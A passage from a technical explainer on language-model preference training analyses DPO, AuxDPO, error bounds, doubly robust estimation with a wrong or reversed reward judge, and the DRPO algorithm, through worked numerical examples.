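DPO and IPO also depend on the reference policy. DPO defines reward relative to the reference, as β log(π/π_ref). If the developer doesn't know which model wrote the answers and uses a substitute as the reference in the loss, the best policy is proportional to the substitute's probabilities times exp(r/β).

Suppose the true reference gives A 50% of the time, but the substitute gives it only 10% of the time. With accurate labels and β = 1, DPO raises A from 10% to 31% with the substitute, compared with 80% with the true reference. The policy improves, but it starts so low that it still usually gives the worse answer. At β = 0.5, A reaches 64% instead of 94%. IPO has the same weakness.

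PPO-based training with a perfect reward model would end at the same policies if the developer used the same substitute in its KL penalty. The methods differ in how they learn the reward. A PPO developer can fit the reward model without knowing the reference policy's probabilities, while DPO needs them to calculate the reward.

### Rewards that the policy cannot express

DPO can go wrong even when the human labels are accurate, the reference policy is correct and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) trace the problem to the assumption, used in the derivation above, that the model can assign any probabilities to the answers. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities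 of others.

Such a policy can express only some rewards in the form β log(π/π_ref). Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, DPO picks the expressible reward that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(true probability that y wins ‖ predicted probability that y wins).

Here n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the two answers. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the policy can express. If the true reward belongs to that set, DPO finds it. Otherwise, the result is a compromise that depends on which pairs are most common in the dataset. The Bradley–Terry judge was a similar compromise when people's preferences contained a cycle, but here the preferences are consistent and the limitation is in the policy.

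The example is a bandit, a problem with one decision and no later consequences. The three possible answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising θ increases the first answer's probability relative to the third's and decreases the second's, so no value of θ can make both the first and second answers more likely than the third.

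Now suppose the dataset has 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and only five of each other pair. People prefer the first answer to the third 73% of the time, so these comparisons push θ up. The other two pairs correctly push it down, but they have too few comparisons to offset this. DPO settles at θ = 0.40, which gives the three answers probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%. The second answer, which is the best, is now the least likely, and the average reward falls to 0.90. IPO makes the same kind of error on this dataset, with an average reward of 0.97. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO settles at θ = −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17. The label distributions are accurate in both datasets, which differ only in the number of comparisons of each pair.

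Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to DPO's reward for each answer in the dataset. Training fits these numbers together with the policy. Left unrestricted, they could explain all the labels and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

E_ref[δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x)] = 0,

where ∇ log π_ref is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises an answer's log probability fastest. This condition allows δ to absorb only the part of the reward that the policy cannot act on near the reference. With a large model, the method enforces the condition approximately, through a penalty in the loss.

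In the example, the condition forces the first and second answers to have the same δ. Raising this shared δ accounts for people's preference for these two answers over the third, so only the comparison between the first and second determines θ. AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 with either dataset, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

The table below shows what happens in the same example when the feedback is reversed. DPO and AuxDPO use the dataset dominated by the first and third answers. Gopalan and colleagues report the DPO and AuxDPO results for accurate feedback, and the other figures follow from the same formulas at β = 1. The last row gives the target of PPO-based training, which is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for this limited policy.

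| Method | θ, accurate feedback | Average reward | θ, reversed feedback | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 1.16 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Penalised objective | −1.00 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Reversing the labels improves DPO's result in this example because it cancels the error from the limited policy. The reversal makes θ move by the same amount in the opposite direction, which is the useful direction here. With accurate labels, DPO finishes slightly below the penalised objective with a reversed reward. The example uses artificial numbers, but it rules out any general claim that accurate labels make DPO safer than a method with a bad judge.

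AuxDPO corrects for the policy's limitations but does not protect against wrong labels. It does more harm than DPO when the labels are reversed. Even with accurate labels, it stops about halfway to the exact optimum, because its derivation relies on an approximation that is reliable only when β is large.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models with roughly 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. In a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the graphics processors.

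In the AuxDPO paper's experiments, AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when training could change only a small part of the model. This fits the paper's explanation, since a more restricted policy can express fewer rewards. It doesn't establish how much of DPO's shortfall in ordinary training comes from this limit, because nobody knows the true reward behind such datasets, and the experiments did not include PPO with a reward model, the method whose results AuxDPO is meant to approach.

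### What the error bounds guarantee

Xu and colleagues take a more general approach. They ask how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall below that of the best policy, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. For PPO-based training, the shortfall is

O(β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖r̂ − r*‖).

For DPO-based training, it is

O(exp(−c/β) + (1/β)·√(v/n) + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖).

O(...) means "at most a constant times this expression". The number of labelled pairs is n, and v measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can choose from. The judge's reward is r̂, the true reward is r*, and π̂_ref is the reference policy that the developer specifies. Double bars denote the typical size of an error, measured as a root mean square (the DPO version is slightly stricter). The constant c is a minimum gap in true reward between the best answer and the next best.

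In both bounds, the first term comes from keeping the policy near the reference policy, and the terms with n come from limited data. The final term is the error in the judge for PPO and the error in the reference policy for DPO. Adding data does not shrink either final term if the developer keeps the same judge or reference policy.

A small β reduces the harm from the penalty, but in DPO's bound it also magnifies the error from limited data. Xu and colleagues balance the two by letting 1/β grow in proportion to log n. (Their paper has β where it should have 1/β.) The term for limited data then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

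A reversed judge has r̂ = −r*, so its error is 2‖r*‖ regardless of the number of labels. For answers A and B, with rewards centred on zero, the error is 1.39. The worst possible policy, which always gives B, falls short of the best policy by exactly 1.39. The bound therefore rules out no policy in this case, even if its unknown constant is as low as 1.

The bound also does not depend on the direction of an error. A judge that triples every true reward (r̂ = 3r*) has the same error as the reversed judge, 2‖r*‖, but ranks every pair correctly. At β = 1, it leads to a policy that gives the better answer 98% of the time, compared with 20% under the reversed judge.

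DPO's bound has no term for a judge, which matches the finding that a separate reversed judge cannot affect DPO. But in the theorem, r* is the reward that generated the labels. If a reversed judge produced them, r* is that judge's reward, and the bound guarantees only that training comes close to the wrong target.

The proof for DPO also needs stronger conditions than the proof for PPO. Every answer must have a minimum probability under both the true and the specified reference policies, and the policy must be able to express the true reward. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, the policy cannot express the true reward, so the falling reward does not contradict the theorem.

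These are upper bounds, so a larger bound does not prove that a method performs worse. Xu and colleagues argue that their bounds are hard to improve, citing matching lower bounds for the data terms and special cases in which PPO's shortfall grows in proportion to the judge's error. They also state that a constant error in the reference policy leaves DPO with a constant shortfall.

That last claim cannot hold in every case. When the substitute reference gave A only 10% of the time, DPO with unlimited accurate labels reached 31% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it would exceed 99.9%. The true shortfall then almost vanishes, but the reference term in the bound stays the same. The bounds show which errors each method is exposed to, but they cannot rank PPO and DPO on a particular dataset. The same theorem covers a doubly robust method that Xu and colleagues propose. The errors in the judge and the reference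 policy enter that method's bound only as a product.

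## Why trusting the judge biases an estimate, and how human labels can correct it

Before training a policy to raise its total preference, a developer needs to estimate it from existing data. People have compared the reference policy's answers only with each other, but total preference depends on how the new policy's answers would fare against the reference policy's. Xu and colleagues compare three estimators. The first trusts the judge, the second reweights the human labels, and the third uses the labels to correct the judge.

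The pair A and B is enough to follow all three. As before, the reference policy gives each answer half the time and people prefer A to B with probability 0.8. The policy under evaluation, called the target policy here, always gives A, so half of its comparisons are against B and half are against another A. Its true total preference is

p* = ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.65.

In each record, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two answers, drawn independently from the reference policy. The human label Z is 1 if the person preferred Y₁ and 0 if they preferred Y₂.

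### The direct method

The direct method uses the judge in place of people. The developer draws new answers from the target policy, has the judge compare each one with the answers in the dataset, and averages the resulting probabilities. The method doesn't use the human labels, except perhaps to fit the judge beforehand.

The expected error of this estimate is

E[ĝ(x, y, y′) − g*(x, y, y′)], with y drawn from the target policy and y′ from the reference policy.

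The estimate's bias is the judge's average error on the comparisons that the target policy would face, which can differ greatly from its average error on the pairs in the dataset. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) make this point in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, a paper on choosing actions such as which advertisement to show. A developer fits the reward model without knowing which policy it will later evaluate, so the model may be accurate mainly on comparisons that don't matter to that evaluation. Gans's rare third answer is an extreme case, because the judge overrated it and it made up 2% of the reference policy's output but all of the final policy's.

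A reversed judge outputs 1 − g* for every comparison. The average of 1 − g* is 1 minus the average of g*, so the direct method returns 1 − p*. In the example, it returns ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.35 instead of 0.65. The error is zero for a policy identical to the reference, whose total preference is 0.5 either way, and grows as a policy becomes better or worse than the reference. A developer who ranks several policies by this estimate gets them in exactly reverse order.

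More data reduces the random error in the direct estimate but not its bias. With 1,000 records, the estimate would typically fall within about 0.003 of the wrong value, 0.35, so a standard error computed from those records would not reveal the bias.

### Reweighting the human labels

Importance sampling leaves the judge out. It uses the importance ratio, written w(y), to make the recorded comparisons stand in for the ones that the target policy would face. For each record, the estimator computes

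½ [w(Y₁) · Z + w(Y₂) · (1 − Z)]

and then averages over the dataset. An answer y appears in the data with frequency π_ref(y|x), and multiplying by w(y) replaces that frequency with π(y|x). The formula counts each record from both sides, once for whether Y₁ won and once for whether Y₂ won.

In the example, w(A) is 1/0.5 = 2 and w(B) is 0. A record with one A and one B contributes 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, so on average it contributes 0.8. A record with two As always contributes 1, and one with two Bs always contributes 0. Mixed records make up half the dataset and the other two kinds make up a quarter each, so the average is 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.65, the correct value.

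A wrong reference policy can affect this estimate, although a reversed judge cannot. If the developer wrongly believes that the reference gives A 80% of the time, the ratio for A drops from 2 to 1.25 and the estimate falls to 0.41.

Importance sampling is also noisy. Developers face the same choice when they use a language model to judge another system's outputs. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), relying on the judge's grades for a large set of outputs biases the estimate, while using a small set graded by people gives an estimate with high variance.

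### Correcting the judge with residuals

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds a correction. For each record it computes

½ [ĝ(π, Y₁) + ĝ(π, Y₂)] + ½ [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] · [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)],

where ĝ(π, Y) is the judge's average probability that an answer from the target policy beats Y. (The prompt x is left out to keep the formula short.) The first part is the direct method. The last bracket is the residual, the difference between what the person chose and what the judge predicted for the same pair.

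When Y₁ is A and Y₂ is B, the reversed judge gives A a 0.2 chance of winning. People choose A 80% of the time, so the residual averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Multiplying this by half the difference in ratios, ½ · (2 − 0) = 1, gives an average correction of +0.6. If the answers come in the other order, the residual averages −0.6 and half the difference in ratios is −1, so the average correction is again +0.6. Two identical answers have equal ratios, so they produce no correction.

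| Answers in the record | Share of records | Importance sampling | Direct part, reversed judge | Average correction | Doubly robust total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two As | 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One A and one B | 50% | 0.80 | 0.35 | +0.60 | 0.95 |
| Two Bs | 25% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| All records | 100% | 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.30 | 0.65 |

The correction averages +0.30, exactly the amount by which the reversed judge lowered the direct estimate. It doesn't require knowing that the judge is reversed, or on which prompts, because the residuals measure the judge's error wherever there are labels. If the judge is correct, the residuals average zero for every pair, so the correction also averages zero even if the ratios are wrong. So either a correct judge or a correct reference policy is enough.

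The method is much older than language models. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace it to work on incomplete data by James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao in 1994 and 1995, and note that estimators developed for sample surveys in the 1970s are also doubly robust. In a survey that some people fail to answer, one model predicts the missing responses and another predicts who responds. The judge corresponds to the first model and the reference policy to the second, since the policy determines which answers receive human labels. Dudík and colleagues applied the technique to evaluating policies. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) applied it to language models, and also describes the weighted term as a bias correction for the outcome model.

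### When the judge and the reference policy are both wrong

If the judge is reversed and we also mistakenly believe that the reference policy gives A 80% of the time, the direct part stays at 0.35, because it uses the recorded answers and needs no reference probabilities. The correction uses a ratio of 1.25 instead of 2, so it shrinks from 0.30 to 0.1875. The total is 0.5375, which is closer to the truth than the direct method's 0.35 but still 0.1125 too low.

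That shortfall is the product of two errors. The judge's error in the direct estimate is −0.30. The error in the reference policy, measured as 1 − π_ref/π̂_ref, is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. Multiplying them gives −0.1125. In general, for a judge whose probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to one, the bias is

E[(ĝ(x, y, y′) − g*(x, y, y′)) · (1 − π_ref(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x))],

averaged over the same comparisons as before. Dudík and colleagues proved the equivalent result for estimators of expected reward. The formula multiplies the errors answer by answer before averaging, so a misstated reference probability does no harm on answers that the judge compares correctly.

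The product of two errors is smaller than either one only if both are less than 1 in size. If the developer instead believes that the reference policy gives A only 20% of the time, the second error is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5, and the correction overshoots.

| Judge | Assumed reference probability of A | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
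| Correct | 80% | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Reversed | 50% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Reversed | 80% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Reversed | 20% | 0.35 | 1.63 | 1.10 |

In the last row, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.45, while the direct method is off by only 0.30. The doubly robust estimate of 1.10 is also impossible, since total preference is a probability and can't exceed 1.

Averaging the importance ratios of the recorded answers would catch this mistake, because the average is 1 when the reference policy is right. Here it is 0.625 when the developer assumes 80%, and 2.5 when they assume 20%. Dividing the correction by that average restores it to 0.30 in both cases. This removes the whole error only because the target policy gives a single answer, so every ratio that contributes is wrong by the same factor. When a policy gives many answers, the reference probabilities can be too high for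 some and too low for others, and the average ratio can be close to 1 by accident.

Statisticians have argued about how doubly robust methods behave when both models are wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true mean of 210 in which half the values were missing. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the variables that determined both the values and the chance of a response. Both of the analyst's models looked sound, and their predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models. Yet none of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than filling in the missing values with an ordinary regression, which is the counterpart of the direct method.

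Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied in *Comment* that this result came from extreme weights and a favourable choice of population. In one rerun of the simulation, a single observed case had an estimated response probability below 1 in 17,000. If the quantity of interest had been a probability, that case alone could have pushed a weighted estimate above 17. When they repeated the simulation with the observed and missing halves swapped, every doubly robust method from the original comparison beat the regression. For highly variable weights, they advise reporting how the estimate changes under different models, or not estimating the mean at all, because the data generally cannot show which situation the analyst is in.

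Because of the dispute, it matters where the answers in preference data came from. A developer who still has the model that generated them can compute its probabilities exactly, and then a wrong judge cannot bias the estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also relies on known probabilities, but for evaluation. A language model grades every output and people grade a sample. The researchers choose the sample, so they know each output's probability of selection. If a developer has to estimate the reference policy, the protection against a reversed judge is only as good as that estimate.

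### The cost in variance

A wrong judge makes the corrected estimate noisier even when the reference policy is exactly right. For the A–B pair, the average squared residual is

g*(1 − g*) + (ĝ − g*)².

The first term is 0.16 and comes from disagreement among people, which no judge can remove. The second term is 0 for a correct judge, 0.09 for a judge that always outputs one half, and 0.36 for the reversed judge. The totals are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.52, respectively.

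The effect on the final estimate is smaller, because records with two identical answers have no correction and some of the variation comes from which answers a record contains. The table gives the variance for the example with the correct reference policy.

| Estimator | Average squared residual, A–B pair | Variance per record | Typical error with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, correct judge | 0.16 | 0.091 | 0.0096 |
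| Doubly robust, judge always one half | 0.25 | 0.103 | 0.0101 |
| Doubly robust, reversed judge | 0.52 | 0.181 | 0.0135 |
| Importance sampling | none | 0.228 | 0.0151 |

With a reversed judge, the developer needs about twice as many labels to reach the precision that a correct judge allows. That is a modest increase for removing an error of 0.30. A judge with no information requires far fewer extra labels than a reversed one, so the need for extra labels comes mainly from confident mistakes.

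Importance sampling does worst in this example, even compared with the doubly robust estimator using a reversed judge, but this isn't always so. If people always preferred A to B, the doubly robust estimator with a reversed judge would have a variance of 0.281 per record, compared with 0.188 for importance sampling. The developer would then do better to discard the judge, and better still to repair it. An average squared residual above 0.25 shows that the judge predicts labels worse than a constant ½ would. The developer could then replace the judge's output ĝ with ½ + λ(ĝ − ½), choosing λ on a separate set of labels. For a reversed judge, the best λ is −1, which corrects it.

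Dudík and colleagues compared the same three kinds of estimator on nine public classification datasets. They revealed the outcome of only one randomly chosen label for each example, so they knew the selection probabilities exactly. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted the outcomes poorly. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the lower variance. Their theory shows that it can lose this advantage when the old policy rarely takes the action the new policy would take. If p is the probability that the old policy takes that action, the judge's squared error is multiplied by (1 − p)/p in the variance, and this factor grows as p shrinks.

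The same thing happens in the A–B example if the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time. The true total preference of always giving A is about 0.80, and the ratio for A is 100. Of 1,000 records, only about 20 contain both answers, and the estimate depends almost entirely on those labels. The typical error is 0.09 with a correct judge and 0.16 with a reversed one. The reversed judge's direct estimate would be 0.20, so the correction still moves the estimate in the right direction, but one dataset could easily give a good policy an estimate of 0.6 or 1.

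Ratios of that size arise easily with language models, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable than the reference policy does, the importance ratio for the whole answer is about 130. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this high variance as a limitation and reduce it by clipping the ratios, which reintroduces some bias.

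### What the correction depends on

The labelled data must cover the target policy's answers. Suppose the target policy always gives a third answer, C, which people prefer to both A and B with probability 0.9, and the reference policy never gives C. A reversed judge puts C's total preference at 0.1. Every recorded answer has an importance ratio of zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.1, however many records there are. Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming an upper limit on the ratio, under both the true and the assumed reference policy. This assumption is demanding for training, which is often meant to produce answers that the reference policy seldom gives.

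The labels must be right as well, because the correction treats them as the truth. If every label is flipped, a correct judge's residual for A against B averages −0.6 instead of zero. The correction is then −0.30, which lowers a correct direct estimate of 0.65 to 0.35. With the right reference policy, the estimator converges on whatever preferences the labels record.

How records entered the dataset also matters. If annotators could skip pairs and tended to skip those in which B was better, the remaining labels would overstate A's advantage. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) lists the corresponding requirement for studies of treatments, that researchers have measured every relevant variable. Using two models, one of them correct, does not make up for a relevant variable missing from both.

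Like a judge's measured accuracy, the corrected estimate applies only to the mix of topics in the dataset. If users ask about other things, the developer would have to reweight the prompts too. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses a related mismatch, where the human ratings do not come from a representative sample of the target population. It combines them with a judge's ratings, which it treats as informative but biased.

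Finally, the judge must not have been trained on the labels used to correct it. If it had memorised them, its residuals would all be zero and the correction would vanish, even though the judge might be wrong about every new answer. Xu and colleagues therefore assume either that the judge and the estimated reference policy come from outside the dataset, or that the developer splits the data, using one part to fit them and the other to compute the correction.

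### A judge that favours the first answer

The doubly robust formula also requires the judge's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to one, a condition Xu and colleagues do not state. Reversed preferences, any Bradley–Terry judge, and the preference model of Zhang and colleagues all meet this condition, but a judge that reads the two answers in sequence may not.

What follows is a derivation from the formula, not a result in the paper. Let e(y, y′) = ĝ(y, y′) − g*(y, y′) be the judge's error with y in first place, and suppose that the reference policy is correct. The direct part has a bias of E[e(y, y′)], where y comes from the target policy and y′ from the reference policy. The correction contains w(Y₁) and w(Y₂) with opposite signs, but multiplies both by the residual for one order of the answers. The term with w(Y₁) contributes −½E[e(y, y′)]. In the term with w(Y₂), the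 target policy's answer is in second place, so the contribution is +½E[e(y′, y)]. Adding the three gives a bias of

½ E[e(y, y′) + e(y′, y)] = ½ E[ĝ(y, y′) + ĝ(y′, y) − 1].

The second form holds because the true probabilities for the two orders add up to one. The correction removes all of the judge's error that changes sign when the answers swap places, and none of the error that stays the same.

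If a judge adds 0.1 to the correct probability of whichever answer comes first, its probabilities for the first answer in the two orders add up to 1.2, so the formula predicts a bias of 0.1. In the example, the direct part is 0.75. For records with A first, the judge predicts 0.9 and the residual averages −0.1, so the correction is −0.1. For records with B first, it predicts 0.3 while people choose B 20% of the time. The residual is again −0.1, but the ratio difference is negative, so the correction is +0.1. The corrections cancel, and the estimate stays at 0.75 even with unlimited accurate labels and the correct reference policy. A reversed judge, though far less accurate, would give 0.65.

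A one-sided version of the formula avoids the problem. For each record, it computes

ĝ(π, Y₂) + w(Y₁) · [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)].

The developer then swaps the answers, replaces Z with 1 − Z, applies the formula again and averages the two results. The target policy's answer is now in first place in both the direct part and the correction. Their biases are E[e(y, y′)] and −E[e(y, y′)], which cancel for any judge. With the position-biased judge, the correction averages −0.1 and brings the estimate from 0.75 back to 0.65. When the judge's scores for the two orders add up to one, the two versions agree on every record, so the one-sided version loses no precision. Xu and colleagues use a one-sided form with swapped pairs in their training loss and present it as a simplification.

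*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) notes that setting the reward estimate to zero turns the doubly robust estimator into importance weighting, and that removing the weighted term leaves the direct method. Xu and colleagues claim a similar reduction for preferences, although their text swaps the two cases. The claim about importance sampling is false for their printed formula, because a judge that outputs zero in both orders has a sum of zero, which makes the bias −0.5 and the estimate in the example 0.15. In the one-sided version, a judge that outputs zero does give importance sampling exactly.

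### Guarantees for estimation and training

Xu and colleagues prove that, under their coverage assumption, the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimator with n records is

V/n + O(‖ĝ − g*‖/n) + O(‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖/n) + O(‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖² · ‖ĝ − g*‖²).

V is the variance per record when the judge and the reference policy are both correct, which is 0.091 in the example. The next two terms are the extra variance from errors in each component, and they vanish as the dataset grows. The last term is the squared bias. It does not shrink with n, but it is zero if either component is correct. (The proof also needs the judge's two orders to add up to one, because it treats a term as averaging zero that otherwise would not.)

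The reversed judge fits this pattern. With the correct reference policy, it raises the mean squared error from 0.091/n to 0.181/n, and both go to zero as n grows. With a reference policy of 80/20, a squared bias of about 0.013 (0.1125²) remains at any sample size, compared with 0.09 for the direct method. In a simulation with film reviews, Xu and colleagues likewise found the largest errors when both components were wrong.

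They also claim that the estimator is efficient, meaning that for large n its mean squared error is about V/n, the smallest any well-behaved estimator can achieve. This requires both components to approach the truth as the data grow, with the product of their errors shrinking faster than 1/√n. Two errors that each shrink like n^(−0.3) meet this condition, even though neither shrinks that fast alone. A reversed judge doesn't meet it because its error never shrinks. The estimate is still consistent, but its mean squared error stays at about twice the minimum.

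The minimum variance applies to a developer who must learn the reference policy from the data. A developer who knows the policy exactly could average the direct part over all of the policy's possible answers, not only the recorded ones, which would cut the variance in the example from 0.091 to 0.08 per record. But the direct part would then also depend on the reference probabilities, so an error in them would bias the estimate even with a perfect judge.

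A second theorem carries the result over from evaluating one policy to choosing among many. Suppose the developer picks the policy with the highest doubly robust estimate minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Its total preference then falls below that of the best available policy by at most

O(β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g*‖),

where v again measures the complexity of the set of policies. Unlike the bounds on expected reward for PPO and DPO, this one does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it also covers preferences that contain cycles. If the reference policy is correct, the final term is zero even for a reversed judge, and the gap closes as the data grow and the developer lowers β.

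The proof compares the chosen policy with the best one. The chosen policy's penalised estimate is at least as high, so it can be worse only if the estimates are wrong. If no policy's estimate is off by more than 0.02, the chosen policy is worse than the best one by at most 0.04 plus an allowance for the penalty. The estimates must therefore be accurate for every policy that training could choose. This is harder than being accurate for one policy fixed in advance, because choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to favour policies whose estimates are too high.

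The coverage assumption also becomes stricter, because the limit on the importance ratio has to hold for all of those policies. The theorem's main statement includes that limit in a constant, but in the proof the data terms and the product of errors both grow at least in proportion to it. If the reference policy gives A half the time, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 2. If the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time, that ratio is 100 and the guarantee is at least 50 times looser.

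## Turning the corrected estimate into a training algorithm

Nobody can compute a doubly robust estimate for every possible policy and pick the best, so training has to move towards the best policy in small steps. Xu and colleagues presented an algorithm for this, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

### One training step

Before training starts, the developer needs a judge and an estimate of the reference policy, both of which stay fixed during training. The developer also doubles the dataset by adding a copy of each record with the two answers swapped and the label Z replaced by 1 − Z. Each training step then runs as follows.

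1. The current policy writes a few fresh answers to each prompt in the batch. Xu and colleagues used three per prompt for summarisation and two for dialogue.
2. The judge compares each fresh answer, Y*, with the record's second answer, Y₂.
3. The program computes the importance ratio of the record's first answer, Y₁, clips it to a fixed range and multiplies it by the residual, Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂).
4. The program uses the fresh answers to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy.
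5. The optimiser changes the policy slightly to lower the total loss.

For one record and one fresh answer, the loss is

−½ [ĝ(Y*, Y₂) · log π(Y*) + c · (Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)) · log π(Y₁)] + β · (ρ − 1 − log ρ).

Here c is the clipped importance ratio of Y₁, which the optimiser treats as a constant, and ρ is π_ref(Y*)/π(Y*). A positive coefficient on an answer's log probability inside the square brackets makes that answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

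The weight the judge gives a new answer is a probability, so it is never negative. But the policy can make one answer more likely only by making others less likely, and on average an answer becomes more likely only when its score is above the mean score of the policy's current answers.

### What a reversed judge does to each term

Suppose again that the reference policy gives A and B equally often, people prefer A with probability 0.8, and the judge is reversed. The fresh-answer term depends only on the judge. The judge gives A an average score of 0.35 against the reference policy's answers and B an average score of 0.65, so this term pushes the model towards B with a strength equal to the gap, 0.30.

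The correction term applies to the recorded answers. As before, the residual averages +0.6 when A comes first and −0.6 when B does, so training raises A's probability and lowers B's. With unclipped ratios, these two effects together push towards A with a strength of 0.60. The net push is 0.30 towards A, the same as a correct judge would have produced without the correction.

This balance lasts only while the fresh answers resemble the recorded ones, because residuals exist only for answers that people have compared. Suppose the policy starts to write a third answer, C, that is not in the dataset and that people prefer to A or B only 10% of the time. The reversed judge gives C a score of 0.9, the highest of the three. With no residual to correct that score, only the KL term limits how often the policy writes C.

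The KL term in the printed loss is weaker than the stated objective suggests. The objective penalises KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is very large when a policy favours answers that the reference policy almost never gives. The loss estimates this divergence correctly, but the optimiser follows the slope of the estimate. With the fresh answers held fixed, the slope with respect to log π(Y*) is β(1 − ρ), which cannot exceed β however rare the answer was under the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's answers, this is the slope of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalises a policy for dropping the reference policy's answers but does little to stop it from adding new ones.

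The difference can be large. Suppose the reference policy gives C once in a million answers, β is 0.04 (the value Xu and colleagues used), and the correction works perfectly for A and B. The policy that maximises the stated objective gives C about 0.1% of the time, while the policy at which the printed loss settles gives C 77% of the time. The factor of ½ contributes slightly to this difference because it halves the preference terms but not the penalty. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not reported in the paper. They also assume that C appears during training, which might never happen with so rare an answer.

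### How clipping restores dependence on the judge

Clipping the importance ratios makes training less noisy, but it also discards part of the correction and brings back the judge's error to the same extent.

Suppose that the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time, people still prefer A to B with probability 0.8, and the policy under evaluation always gives A. Its true total preference is

0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.77.

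The reversed judge's direct estimate is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.23. In the doubled dataset, 9% of records have A first and B second, with an average residual of +0.6. The importance ratio for A is 1/0.1 = 10, so the correction is 0.09 · 0.6 · 10 = 0.54. The corrected estimate is again 0.23 + 0.54 = 0.77.

For training, Xu and colleagues set the clipping range to [0.04, 2.5]. The cap of 2.5 reduces the correction to 0.135 and the estimate to 0.365. The floor of 0.04 takes off another 0.002. A policy whose answers people prefer 77% of the time now looks worse than the unchanged reference policy, which scores 0.5. This example also applies the formulas to invented preferences.

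Capping the ratio has the same effect as using a mistaken reference policy. A ratio of 2.5 would be right if the reference policy gave A 40% of the time. The cap keeps only a quarter of the correction, so three quarters of the judge's error of −0.54 stays in the estimate. The cap would do no harm if the judge were correct, but when the judge is wrong, even a developer who knows the reference policy exactly loses protection on answers whose ratio exceeds the cap.

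Training degrades less than estimation. The table compares the two at different caps, without the floor or the KL penalty, starting from the reference policy.

| Cap on the ratio | Estimate for always giving A | Share of A where training settles | True total preference there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.284 | 23% | 0.54 |
| 2.5 | 0.365 | 56% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.77 |
| None | 0.770 | 100% | 0.77 |

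With a cap of 2.5, the correction outweighs the judge's pull towards B only until A reaches 56%, so training stalls there, at a policy that is still better than the reference. The loss treats the capped ratio as a constant, so the cap weakens the gradient from records with A first without removing it, as Xu and colleagues intended. If the optimiser differentiated the capped ratio, those records would contribute no gradient once the ratio reached the cap, and training would stall at 25%. Adding the printed KL term at β = 0.04 lowers the 56% to about 40%, compared with 77% when the judge is correct.

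The setting could also mean a range of 0.96 to 3.5, because the loss writes the limits as 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂, and 0.04 and 2.5 may be the values of ε₁ and ε₂. The estimate in the example would hardly change, at 0.367, but training without the penalty would converge fully to A because the high floor keeps a strong push against B.

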